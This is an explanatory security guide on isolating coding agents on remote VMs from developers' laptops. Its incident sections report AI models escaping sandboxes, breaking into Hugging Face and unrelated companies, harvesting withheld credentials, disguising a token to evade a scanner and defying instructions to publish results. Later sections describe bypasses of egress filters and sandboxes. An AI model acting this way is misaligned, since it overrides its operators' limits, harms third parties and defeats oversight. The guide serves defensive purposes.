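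The task file and the hook settings are the easiest to bring back to the laptop because both are ordinary project files, which can be committed, pushed and fetched like any others. Cursor's update addresses Cursor's own handling of the hook settings, but other products on the laptop may read the same file. Jamf's report shows that criminals use task files in attacks, although the victims it describes cloned the projects from strangers, not from their own VMs.

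Both Git findings depend on a repository's settings, so the risk to the laptop depends on whether those settings reach it. Synchronising the folder copies them across, but a Git fetch does not. The flaw in Codex's list of safe commands hardly matters on a VM where the coding agent works without approval prompts, because the agent can change the settings there anyway.

A synchronised folder would include a virtual environment's Python interpreter, but a Git branch normally would not, because most projects configure Git to ignore virtual environments. An environment built on a Linux VM usually doesn't work on a Mac or Windows laptop, so developers have a practical reason to exclude it from synchronisation even if they have never heard of this flaw.

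### Synchronised folder, fetched branch or reviewed patch

Suppose the coding agent in the running example has finished a feature, and the developer wants the code on the laptop. The developer could keep the project in a synchronised folder, fetch the branch with Git, or take only a patch, which is a text file that lists the changes line by line. The table assumes that the VM is hostile and that the laptop's Git is up to date.

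| What could reach the laptop | Synchronised folder | Fetched branch | Reviewed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git settings and installed hooks | Yes | No, apart from nested repositories | No, apart from nested repositories |
| Hooks in a shared project folder | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer accepts them |
| Task files and tool settings | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer accepts them |
| Virtual environments | Yes, unless excluded | Only if someone committed them | Only if the reviewer accepts them |
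| Tests and build scripts | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer accepts them |
| When the project files change | At any time | When the developer checks out or merges the branch | When the developer applies the patch |

The synchronised folder is the worst choice for a project. It copies the most back to the laptop, and it lets the VM change files while the editor has them open or after the developer has reviewed them. Synchronising only from the laptop to the VM avoids this, but it doesn't bring the agent's work back.

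A fetched branch is much better. Fetching adds the new commits to the laptop's history but doesn't touch the working files, so the developer can read the changes before checking out the branch. Many people skip this chance to review by using Git's pull command, which fetches and merges in one step. The developer can also read the pull request on the hosting service's website before fetching the branch.

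With that habit, a fetched branch is nearly as safe as a reviewed patch. With a patch, though, the developer has one fixed file to check and can't easily skip the review. A patch also leaves out the coding agent's intermediate commits, which may contain files that a later commit removed. Reviewers should look first at anything that can start programs: files whose names begin with a dot, hook folders, submodules, build scripts and lists of dependencies. It is best to read a patch before applying it, even as a trial, because one of Git's commands for applying patches runs the laptop's hooks. If those hooks are linked to a project folder, the patch may have changed them.

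Reviewers can miss harmful code even when changes are presented in a better format. A coding agent can change thousands of lines in an afternoon, and few people read a long list of package versions carefully. The harmful code may also be missing from the patch. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a harmless-looking repository led Claude Code to fetch harmful code during setup, so someone who reviewed only the repository's files would not have seen it.

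Logs and screenshots don't need any of these measures. The developer can keep the convenience of Domenic's file sharing for them by using a separate folder that contains no repository and that no editor opens as a project.

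## Have AI agents used routes like these on their own?

People devised nearly all of the attacks described so far, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported several cases in which a model crossed a boundary by a route it had found itself. Interpreting these cases requires knowing what the model was told to do. Escaping on instruction shows that a model has the capability, while trying to escape during ordinary work also shows a propensity, which is more worrying for a developer using the model for routine tasks. Several of the best-known cases fall in between, because the developers told the model to break into a practice target and it went on to break into real companies' systems.

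### Told to escape

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an escape that a model had been told to attempt, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published account of the model's tests and risks). A simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured computer that was supposed to reach only a few approved services, and told it to get out and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who had not expected the message.

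Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but public, apparently to demonstrate its success. This worried Anthropic more than the escape, which the model had been instructed to attempt.

The model did not reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which were on a separate computer. In a harder test by outside evaluators, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

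The weak point was egress control, which limits the outside addresses a sandbox can contact. No connection to anyone's laptop was involved. A remote VM that is allowed to contact only a package registry and a Git service relies on the same kind of limit.

### Told to attack a test target: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Many copies of the models ran at once, each on its own task.

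The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They installed software from a package service inside OpenAI's network, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential.

- **26 June:** Copies of the models used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the package service.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, so it continued.
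- **4–7 July:** The package service failed under the load. OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new tasks and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** The models reached the internet through the rebuilt service.
- **9 July:** Two copies separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting to the internet from there, and it got out through the package service instead.
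- **10 July:** One copy found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.
- **11–13 July:** The models broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

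OpenAI says the models were looking for answers to their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed with one another. Training had made the research model very persistent and had sometimes rewarded it for similar workarounds. Messages from other copies then led more copies to join in. OpenAI fairly calls this a rare combination of events, but the earlier alert gave the company a chance to intervene two weeks before the intrusion.

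The shared credential was meant for reading packages, but through a flaw in the service it gave administrator rights. A developer who gives an agent a narrow token is therefore relying on the service to enforce the token's limits. The models also had to break out of a sandbox to control the virtual machine around it, whereas Domenic's coding agents have administrator rights on their VM from the start. On 9 July, a network control outside the models' virtual machine briefly stopped the model.

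On 13 July, the models used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private repositories and open a draft pull request. This started an automatic job that ran their code, although nobody had merged the change. A push from the example's VM could carry the same risk.

### Told to attack a test target: Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at the time had not noticed anything.

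Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In all four incidents, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, there was.

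- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had a nearly identical name. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.
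- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It searched nearby addresses, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command for doing so did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

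In July, Anthropic described the first three as mainly operational failures, in which the models believed that the real internet was part of a simulation. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning in favour of continuing the task.

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

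The internet connection was already open, though neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew, so none of the four had to force its way online. The sessions lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Huang made a similar discovery on a much smaller scale when a Git login reappeared on the Raspberry Pi.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model misused internet access that the institute had deliberately given it.

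### Told to do ordinary work

Some cases involved no hacking task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions ask for results as a GitHub pull request, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it, then opened the public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

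This happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, which is not quite everyday use, but nobody had asked the model to escape. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly. By then, other contestants had already seen the idea, and they went on to use it. OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed the model's problems in general, but it doesn't explain how staff noticed this one or whose GitHub login the model used.

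OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the model's persistence. The model also had conflicting instructions, and it followed text in the project over the user's request. This resembles a prompt injection, except that the people who wrote the text meant no harm. Many repositories contain a similar file telling contributors where to send their work.

On another task, the same model disguised a login token to get it past a scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sessions, and later restored limited access. OpenAI also replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards missed a few actions that OpenAI considered minor. In one case, the model found that something it had been using was gone, and logged in over SSH to other cloud machines belonging to the same employee. It also tried to enter other employees' machines but failed. According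 to OpenAI, there was no good reason for either.

Anthropic saw models search for credentials during its staff's daily work. According to the system card, early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and obtained logins that staff had deliberately withheld, for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API. One altered a running tool server to try to change where it sent data. Some of these attempts came after the software surrounding the model had warned it not to work around the obstacle.

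Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Its automatic monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Before staff began using the model, a 24-hour round of tests had missed the worst of this behaviour.

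OpenAI's technical report shows that its models had also tried to get out during office-style training tasks, weeks before the hacking tests went wrong. On 8 May, a model had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't download. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Five days later, a model searching for a missing protein file used a stranger's Hugging Face token that was exposed online.

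### How close these cases come to the reverse channels

The table matches each case with the most similar connection, credential or file in the example of the developer with a laptop and a remote VM.

| Case | Instruction | What the model used | Nearest match in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, escape test | Escape | A restricted route to the internet | The VM's own internet connection |
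| Hugging Face incident | Solve hacking tasks | A shared package login, then other people's credentials | Tokens stored on the VM |
| Mythos 5 | Attack a fictional target | A package that other machines installed | Returned code that runs on the laptop |
| Opus 4.7, the research model and Opus 4.6 | Attack a fictional target | Internet access left open by mistake | A connection the developer has forgotten |
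| NanoGPT pull request | Improve a program and report on Slack | A weakness in the sandbox | The VM's Git login and internet connection |
| SSH logins in OpenAI's replay | Ordinary work | Access to the owner's other machines | SSH from the VM to the production server or laptop |
| Mythos Preview, staff use | Ordinary work | Logins held by running programs | Tokens in the VM's environment variables |

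The SSH logins are the closest match, because the model moved from one of its owner's machines to another without being told to. But those machines were in the cloud, and OpenAI does not explain how the logins worked, so the case is not evidence that a model has misused a forwarded key agent.

Most of the rows involve credentials, and in several cases the model needed no new software flaw to use them. None of the accounts mentions the connection between an editor and a remote machine. The closest parallel to a returned file is the PyPI package, which ran on machines whose owners had installed it themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, models also replaced a trusted item in OpenAI's package service with their own version to try to get another test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

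### No public case of a laptop reached from a remote VM

One web search and one news search in early December 2026 found no public report of a coding agent reaching a developer's laptop from a remote VM, on instruction or on its own. Two searches are too few to rule out that it has happened.

The nearest case involved a VM on the user's own computer. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that in July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork out of a VM and into the Mac that hosted it. From there, Cowork could have taken SSH keys and cloud credentials. The researchers set up the escape, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem. Cowork now runs in the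 cloud by default, but SC Media UK notes that people who run it locally are still exposed.

Calif's route crosses the relevant boundary, from a server to a laptop, but people found it and no model was involved. Elastic, a security company, has published records of coding agents doing alarming things on developers' laptops, such as making a local service reachable from the internet. Those agents were already running on the laptops, so they had no remote sandbox to leave.

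A real case could easily go unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic keep transcripts and have staff to search them, yet Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents. A developer working alone may have no record of the requests the remote VM sent to the laptop. Elastic's analysts had detailed records from one Mac and still could not tell whether the activity was an intrusion or a developer managing a dashboard with a coding agent's help. There may also be little to report, since the products that connect laptops to remote coding agents are new and many laptops do not accept SSH logins.

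### What this means for everyday coding

The hacking tests are a poor guide to how often a coding agent would misbehave while building a website. The companies had removed safeguards, told the models to attack something, and in some cases set tasks that may have been impossible. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its Codex product. OpenAI measured this on ExploitGym, so the result may not carry over to long sessions of ordinary programming.

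The cases from ordinary work are better evidence, and they suggest that such behaviour happens, but rarely. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is an upper limit for one company's internal use. At that limit, a coding agent that produces a thousand responses a day would try to get around a restriction about once every ten days. The actual rate may be far lower, and many of the attempts Anthropic detected failed. But a developer who runs several coding agents every night for a year could still see an attempt.

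Most of the cases began when the model lacked a file, login, working target or network connection that it needed. Anthropic found that attempts were most common when the model lacked access or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A remote VM can create this situation by design, for instance when closing the laptop cuts off a forwarded key agent in the middle of a task. The model might then use a broader token left elsewhere on the VM instead.

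Instructions help, but they can become less effective during a long session. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training could improve this.

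Models also differ in how often they try to cross a sandbox boundary. Anthropic built simulated programming tasks that a model could not finish without crossing one. The share of runs in which a model tried ranged from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models generally tried less often, but Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, more often than several older models.

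## Which protective measures hold up?

Choosing a model that rarely tries to cross a boundary helps, but a compromised package on the remote VM does the same damage whichever model the developer uses. It is safer to judge each measure as if an attacker controls the whole VM, including its administrator account. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes for AI-written code, already assumes that the code is hostile and may have full control of the VM's operating system, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

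### Outside the VM, inside it, or up to a person

Attackers on the VM cannot switch off a measure that the laptop or an outside service enforces. If the laptop's SSH program doesn't offer agent forwarding, no program on the VM can turn it on. GitHub likewise enforces branch protection by checking each push on its own servers. These measures can still have bugs, and they don't stop an attacker from misusing the requests they allow.

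Measures inside the VM don't hold up against an attacker with administrator rights, who can delete firewall rules, edit the coding agent's settings or replace the program that checks its commands. Many such measures are weak even against someone without those rights. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers ran the proposals in a sandbox to see if they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

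Rules inside the VM are still useful against ordinary mistakes. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier model decides whether to allow each command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. That is a good result for accidents, but an attacker can try again after a failed attempt.

Approval prompts only work if the person reading them pays attention. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Adding a sandbox that lets the coding agent work freely within set limits cut the number of prompts by 84%, which should make the remaining ones easier to take seriously.

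Users can also give the harmful instruction themselves. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked routine but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access help here, since the user appears to want the action.

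### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

Isolation limits what sandboxed code can do to the computer that hosts it. A sandbox on the developer's laptop is on the same computer as the developer's files, but a rented VM runs on a cloud company's server, so a breakout there first endangers the company and its other customers. Stronger isolation of a rented VM does not protect a forwarded key agent or a connected editor, because those connections are meant to cross the boundary. The type of isolation matters more when the developer uses the laptop to run code the agent returns, or runs several coding agents on one desktop computer.

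A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a compromise between a container, which shares the host's kernel, and a microVM, which has its own. It is a program that imitates a kernel. It handles many of the sandboxed code's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products with their default settings on one Linux server. It selects 14 kernel features, each linked to a family of known attacks, and counts how many of them code in each sandbox could reach.

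| Product | Type | Risky features within reach | Updates to the isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 of 14 | Continuous |
| E2B | MicroVM | 7 of 14 | Default version for self-hosting unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 of 14 | Every one to three months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 of 14 | Arrive with Docker's packages |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 of 14 | Last updated in February 2025 |

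Two of the three microVM products did no better than the container on this count, but the same count can carry different risks for the host. Code in Daytona's container uses the host's kernel, so a successful attack on that kernel is an attack on the host. In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to get through the software that runs the VM. A reachable feature may also have no flaw left to exploit.

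The update column is more useful to a developer choosing a product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but some products kept using old versions for more than a year. Customers of E2B's hosted service can't see which version of the isolation software it uses. microsandbox's isolation software has no published vulnerabilities, but that is weak evidence of safety because its makers don't run automated tests on it and no academic study has examined it.

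The study gives no overall ranking. It covers only operators who run untrusted code on their own equipment and excludes attacks between customers who share a cloud server, so its results apply better to a spare desktop in another room than to a rented VM.

A newer finding shows that code inside a microVM can still exploit flaws in the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw in Linux's networking code, CVE-2026-99999, that a researcher found during a Vercel security challenge. Code inside one of Vercel's live sandboxes could read the host's memory about 32 bytes at a time. On test machines set up like Vercel's, the researcher also crashed the host and gained administrator control of it. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reasoning under human direction.

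The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks, and Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets. Linux's developers have added a check that fixes the flaw, although the check's author calls it "a defence in depth measure". The cloud company is responsible for applying the fix to a rented VM's host, but a developer who runs microVMs at home has to update the host as well as the sandbox.

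Containers have had comparable flaws. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts many containers, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. Replit, whose users build software in its cloud, rebuilt its sandboxes on microVMs for stronger isolation (Abdulhussein, 2026, *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*). Not everyone considers microVMs necessary. *Agentic Coding*, the UK courts service (HMCTS) rules for its developers, requires a container to separate a coding agent from other workspaces.

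The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice includes a four-level scale for isolation. At the bottom, an agent runs alongside other work with no isolation, and at the top it has dedicated hardware. A desktop used only for the coding agent is close to the top, whereas Lhotka's office desktop, with its repositories and cluster access, is not. The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation, because agents may find flaws in any one of them.

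An up-to-date microVM is a better choice than a container alone for running code from the remote sandbox on the laptop. The developer can run a container inside the microVM as a second layer. A microVM that nobody updates is harder to recommend over a container that receives fixes promptly.

### What egress control can stop

An attacker who controls the remote VM may not need to break out of it. A program there can send private code to an outside server or use a stolen login over the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that the incident in its tests was not a sandbox escape, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

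A filter inside the VM offers little protection from its administrator. Vercel instead puts the filter on the host. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how it works:

1. The host sends the VM's outgoing connections and its DNS queries, which look up the addresses of named sites, through the filter.
2. When the VM opens an encrypted connection, the filter reads the site's name from the unencrypted opening message. It checks the name against a list of permitted sites and the numerical address against separate rules.
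3. Most permitted connections then continue without the filter decrypting them.
4. For sites the customer selects, the filter decrypts the request, checks details such as the page and type of action, and can add a credential. In those cases it also acts as a credential broker.

The rules can change while the VM is running. Tuttle suggests allowing access to a package registry during setup and removing that access before the coding agent's code runs. A malicious package could still act during installation, as it could in the setup phase of Codex's cloud service.

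In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel's filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that AIR exploited how servers check digital certificates to make an approved server pass information to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server itself, so the filter had nothing to block. Tuttle had warned in August that a trusted service could become a relay.

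AIR said Vercel had no fix when the report appeared on 13 October and needed time to develop one. AIR had found no attacks that used the flaw but could not rule them out. The demonstration is good evidence that a filter outside the VM can still leak. Such filters can still be useful, because an attacker with an open connection wouldn't need a relay.

Sometimes an approved site has a function that the developer overlooked. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, has to contact Anthropic's API. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account through that API. Anthropic now describes each permitted site as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a site lets the agent use any function the site offers.

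Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't otherwise identify which requests come from Cowork. This means an attacker with administrator rights in the VM might be able to interfere with it. The fix is good against a misled model but less convincing against such an attacker.

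The developer in the example has a similar problem with GitHub, which the coding agent needs. If the filter permits all of GitHub, a program on the VM could send private code to an attacker's account. A proxy that permits only one repository would prevent this, but it would take extra setup and cause some downloads to fail.

A product's description of its network limits may also be wrong. BeyondTrust found that the "sandbox" mode of Amazon's AgentCore service still allowed DNS queries, which can carry data out. Amazon deployed a fix in November 2025 and then withdrew it, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. Amazon later changed the documentation and recommended another mode for stricter isolation. Before relying on a filter, a developer should try a few forbidden connections from the VM, including DNS queries.

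The NCSC recommends blocking connections by default and also has a four-level scale for network access. The top level allows no external network access and requires a model that runs locally. Few developers will want that for ordinary coding, since it rules out the hosted models they probably use. An outside filter with a short list of permitted sites is a reasonable compromise.

Egress control leaves the editor connection open and a forwarded key agent accessible, because the laptop opens both connections and a filter on the VM's outgoing connections normally lets the replies through. The filter can still stop the VM from using a forwarded key to log in to the production server. If the two machines share a private network, as Domenic's do, the developer also needs to block the VM in that network's own rules, because the traffic may already be encrypted when it reaches an outside filter.

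### Claude Cowork and virtual machines on the laptop

Cowork originally ran Claude in a VM on the user's computer. The user shares a chosen folder with the VM, while the main credentials stay in the computer's keychain. Each session receives a limited token that can expire or be revoked separately from the user's login. Anthropic says two of the VM's six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would survive an attacker with administrator rights inside the VM. Code inside the VM enforces the other four.

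In July 2026, researchers at Armadin reported two weaknesses in Cowork for Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) explains that an attacker already running code on the Windows computer could use one to gain administrator rights in the VM and the other to remove the VM's network limits. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer.

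Anthropic is mostly right, because Cowork's VM is supposed to protect the computer from the code inside the VM, while Armadin's attacker starts on the computer and can probably already reach the user's files. But that attacker could also hide in the VM, and Anthropic acknowledges that security software on the computer cannot monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

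The other July finding, from Accomplish AI, is more relevant to coding agents because the attack started inside the VM and reached the user's Mac. With a remote VM, a similar breakout would reach the cloud company's server instead. The developer's laptop is a separate machine with its own disk, and it runs no VM software for the coding agent to attack. Connecting a desktop editor can remove much of this protection, because the route Calif found doesn't require breaking out of the VM.

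### Comparing the measures

Experiments don't yet show whether a stronger sandbox or a login with narrower access protects a developer better. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark. The comparison below therefore relies on how the connections work and on known failures.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reported on 30 November that a malicious third-party kit, a packaged configuration for a coding agent, could get around the credential broker in Docker Sandboxes. After the developer approved the kit once, a later update could send the real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. A broker should ask for new approval whenever someone changes where it may send a secret.

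There is less direct evidence for rebuilding the VM. Agentic Software Engineering describes development containers that start afresh from their configuration each time, which gives a clean boundary but requires reinstalling tools. Rebuilding helps only if the old machine cannot write to the configuration or pass files to the new one. Anthropic warns that harmful instructions can persist in a coding agent's memory files and load again at each start. Copying the old home directory to the new VM would preserve them.

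| Measure | Works against a hostile VM? | Channel it closes | What remains open | Evidence | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forwarding off | Yes | Use of the laptop's SSH keys | Logins stored on the VM | Strong: follows from the protocol | Git needs another login |
| Separate identity for one repository | Yes, if the service enforces it | Access to other repositories | Harmful changes to that one | Strong: service permissions, and past thefts of broad tokens | Setup and renewal |
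| Credential broker outside the VM | Mostly | Copying the secret | Permitted requests | Mixed: sound design, but Docker's had a serious flaw | Another service to maintain |
| Plain terminal instead of a desktop editor | Mostly | The editor's access to the laptop | Bugs in the terminal program | Good: Calif's finding and Microsoft's warning | Loss of editing and debugging features |
| Reviewed patch | Depends on the reviewer | Copied Git settings and hooks | Harmful code that looks normal | Good for Git settings, weaker for long patches | Time to read every change |
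| Returned code runs only in a sandbox | Yes, if that sandbox holds no secrets | Tests and build scripts on the laptop | Harmful code that later reaches customers | Good: such code otherwise has the developer's permissions | Slower local testing |
| New VM after each task | Yes, if an outside service rebuilds it | Malware and logins left on the VM | Stolen data, pushed code and returned files | Limited: mainly reasoning | Reinstallation and lost state |
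| Egress control outside the VM | Mostly | Direct contact with unapproved sites | Misuse of approved sites | Good, with known failures at Vercel and Amazon | Blocked downloads |
| Stronger isolation | Mostly | Breakouts to the host | All the connections to the laptop | Good: tests and published flaws | Little for a rented VM |
| Approval prompts on the laptop | Depends on the user | Actions the user refuses | Actions the user approves | Weak: 93% approval and falling attention | Frequent interruptions |
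| Command rules inside the VM | No | Some accidental actions | Anything an administrator can do | Weak: most tested lists were fragile | Occasional blocked commands |

### Hardening the example

Before hardening the VM, the developer can consider whether a task needs a coding agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre, the NCSC and other agencies, recommends considering lower-risk options for repetitive tasks. For example, a short script that updates version numbers doesn't need access to a language model or the whole repository.

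Suppose the developer needs the coding agent and starts with a permissive setup. SSH agent forwarding is on, the VM has the developer's own GitHub login, VS Code connects over SSH, and the VM can log in to the laptop to share files. An attacker on the VM could act as the developer on other systems, or read data or run code on the laptop. The steps below are in rough order of benefit.

1. **Remove the developer's logins from the VM.** The developer turns off agent forwarding, revokes the stored GitHub login and gives the coding agent its own identity for one repository. On GitHub, the live branch accepts only changes that the developer has approved, and the coding agent's pushes can't start jobs that hold secrets. All three outcomes remain possible, because the VM can still reach the laptop and the editor's Git helper. A stolen token alone, however, no longer gives access to the live site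 or other repositories.

2. **Close the live routes to the laptop.** The developer blocks logins from the VM to the laptop and uses a plain terminal instead of the desktop editor. Someone who can't give up the editor could run it in a separate VM on the laptop that holds no personal files or keys. All three outcomes are still possible if the developer later runs a malicious returned file on the laptop. Otherwise, the attacker would need a flaw in the terminal or other software.

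3. **Change how work returns.** The developer stops synchronising the project, reads each patch before applying it, and runs the code only in a fresh sandbox without credentials. Running code on the laptop and reading its data now require a software flaw or a mistake, such as opening the project as trusted too soon. The same is true of acting as the developer. The attacker can still use the coding agent's identity to propose harmful changes, and one that passes review would reach customers.

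4. **Limit outgoing connections.** A filter outside the VM permits the model service, the repository and the package registry. The three outcomes remain possible in the same limited ways as after the previous step. It becomes harder to steal the project's code or attack other systems from the VM, though approved sites may still provide a way out.

5. **Put a broker in front of the Git login.** The attacker can no longer copy the coding agent's Git token, only use it through the broker. The three outcomes are unchanged, and harmful pushes to the repository are still possible. For a narrow token that expires after a day, the extra protection may not justify the work of running a broker.

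6. **Rebuild the VM after each task.** An outside service creates the new VM from a configuration that the old one couldn't change. An attacker then has to get in again for the next task. All three outcomes remain possible through a mistake or flaw, and rebuilding can't recall a malicious file that the laptop has already fetched.

The first three steps matter most, and none requires a specialist security product. The second is probably the hardest to accept for people who work in VS Code all day. They could keep much of the convenience by using the editor for trusted machines and a terminal for the coding agent's VM.

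### What to log before anything goes wrong

An attacker with administrator rights can alter or erase logs stored on the VM. The NCSC recommends protecting logs and, where possible, making them impossible to change. Turner lists the coding agent's transcripts, access logs, proxy activity and network traffic among the records to keep. Most of these should go to another service as events happen, through a login that can add records but not delete them.

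In the example, the most useful records are GitHub's account log, login attempts on the production server and laptop, and the egress filter's decisions. The developer should also record when the editor was connected and where each returned branch ran, because those details determine whether the laptop might be affected.

Giving the coding agent a separate identity makes its actions easier to distinguish from the developer's. But Anthropic notes that data theft by a misled model may appear in a log as a successful, authorised request. Even a complete log may therefore record the transfer without showing that it was theft.

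The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people can watch, before allowing unattended work at night. This is sensible after changing a network filter or adding a new tool.

### What to revoke after a suspected compromise

The first step is to stop the activity, and the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". This may require cutting access to the network and the model service as well as stopping the coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent's execution environment from the supporting infrastructure and model service where possible.

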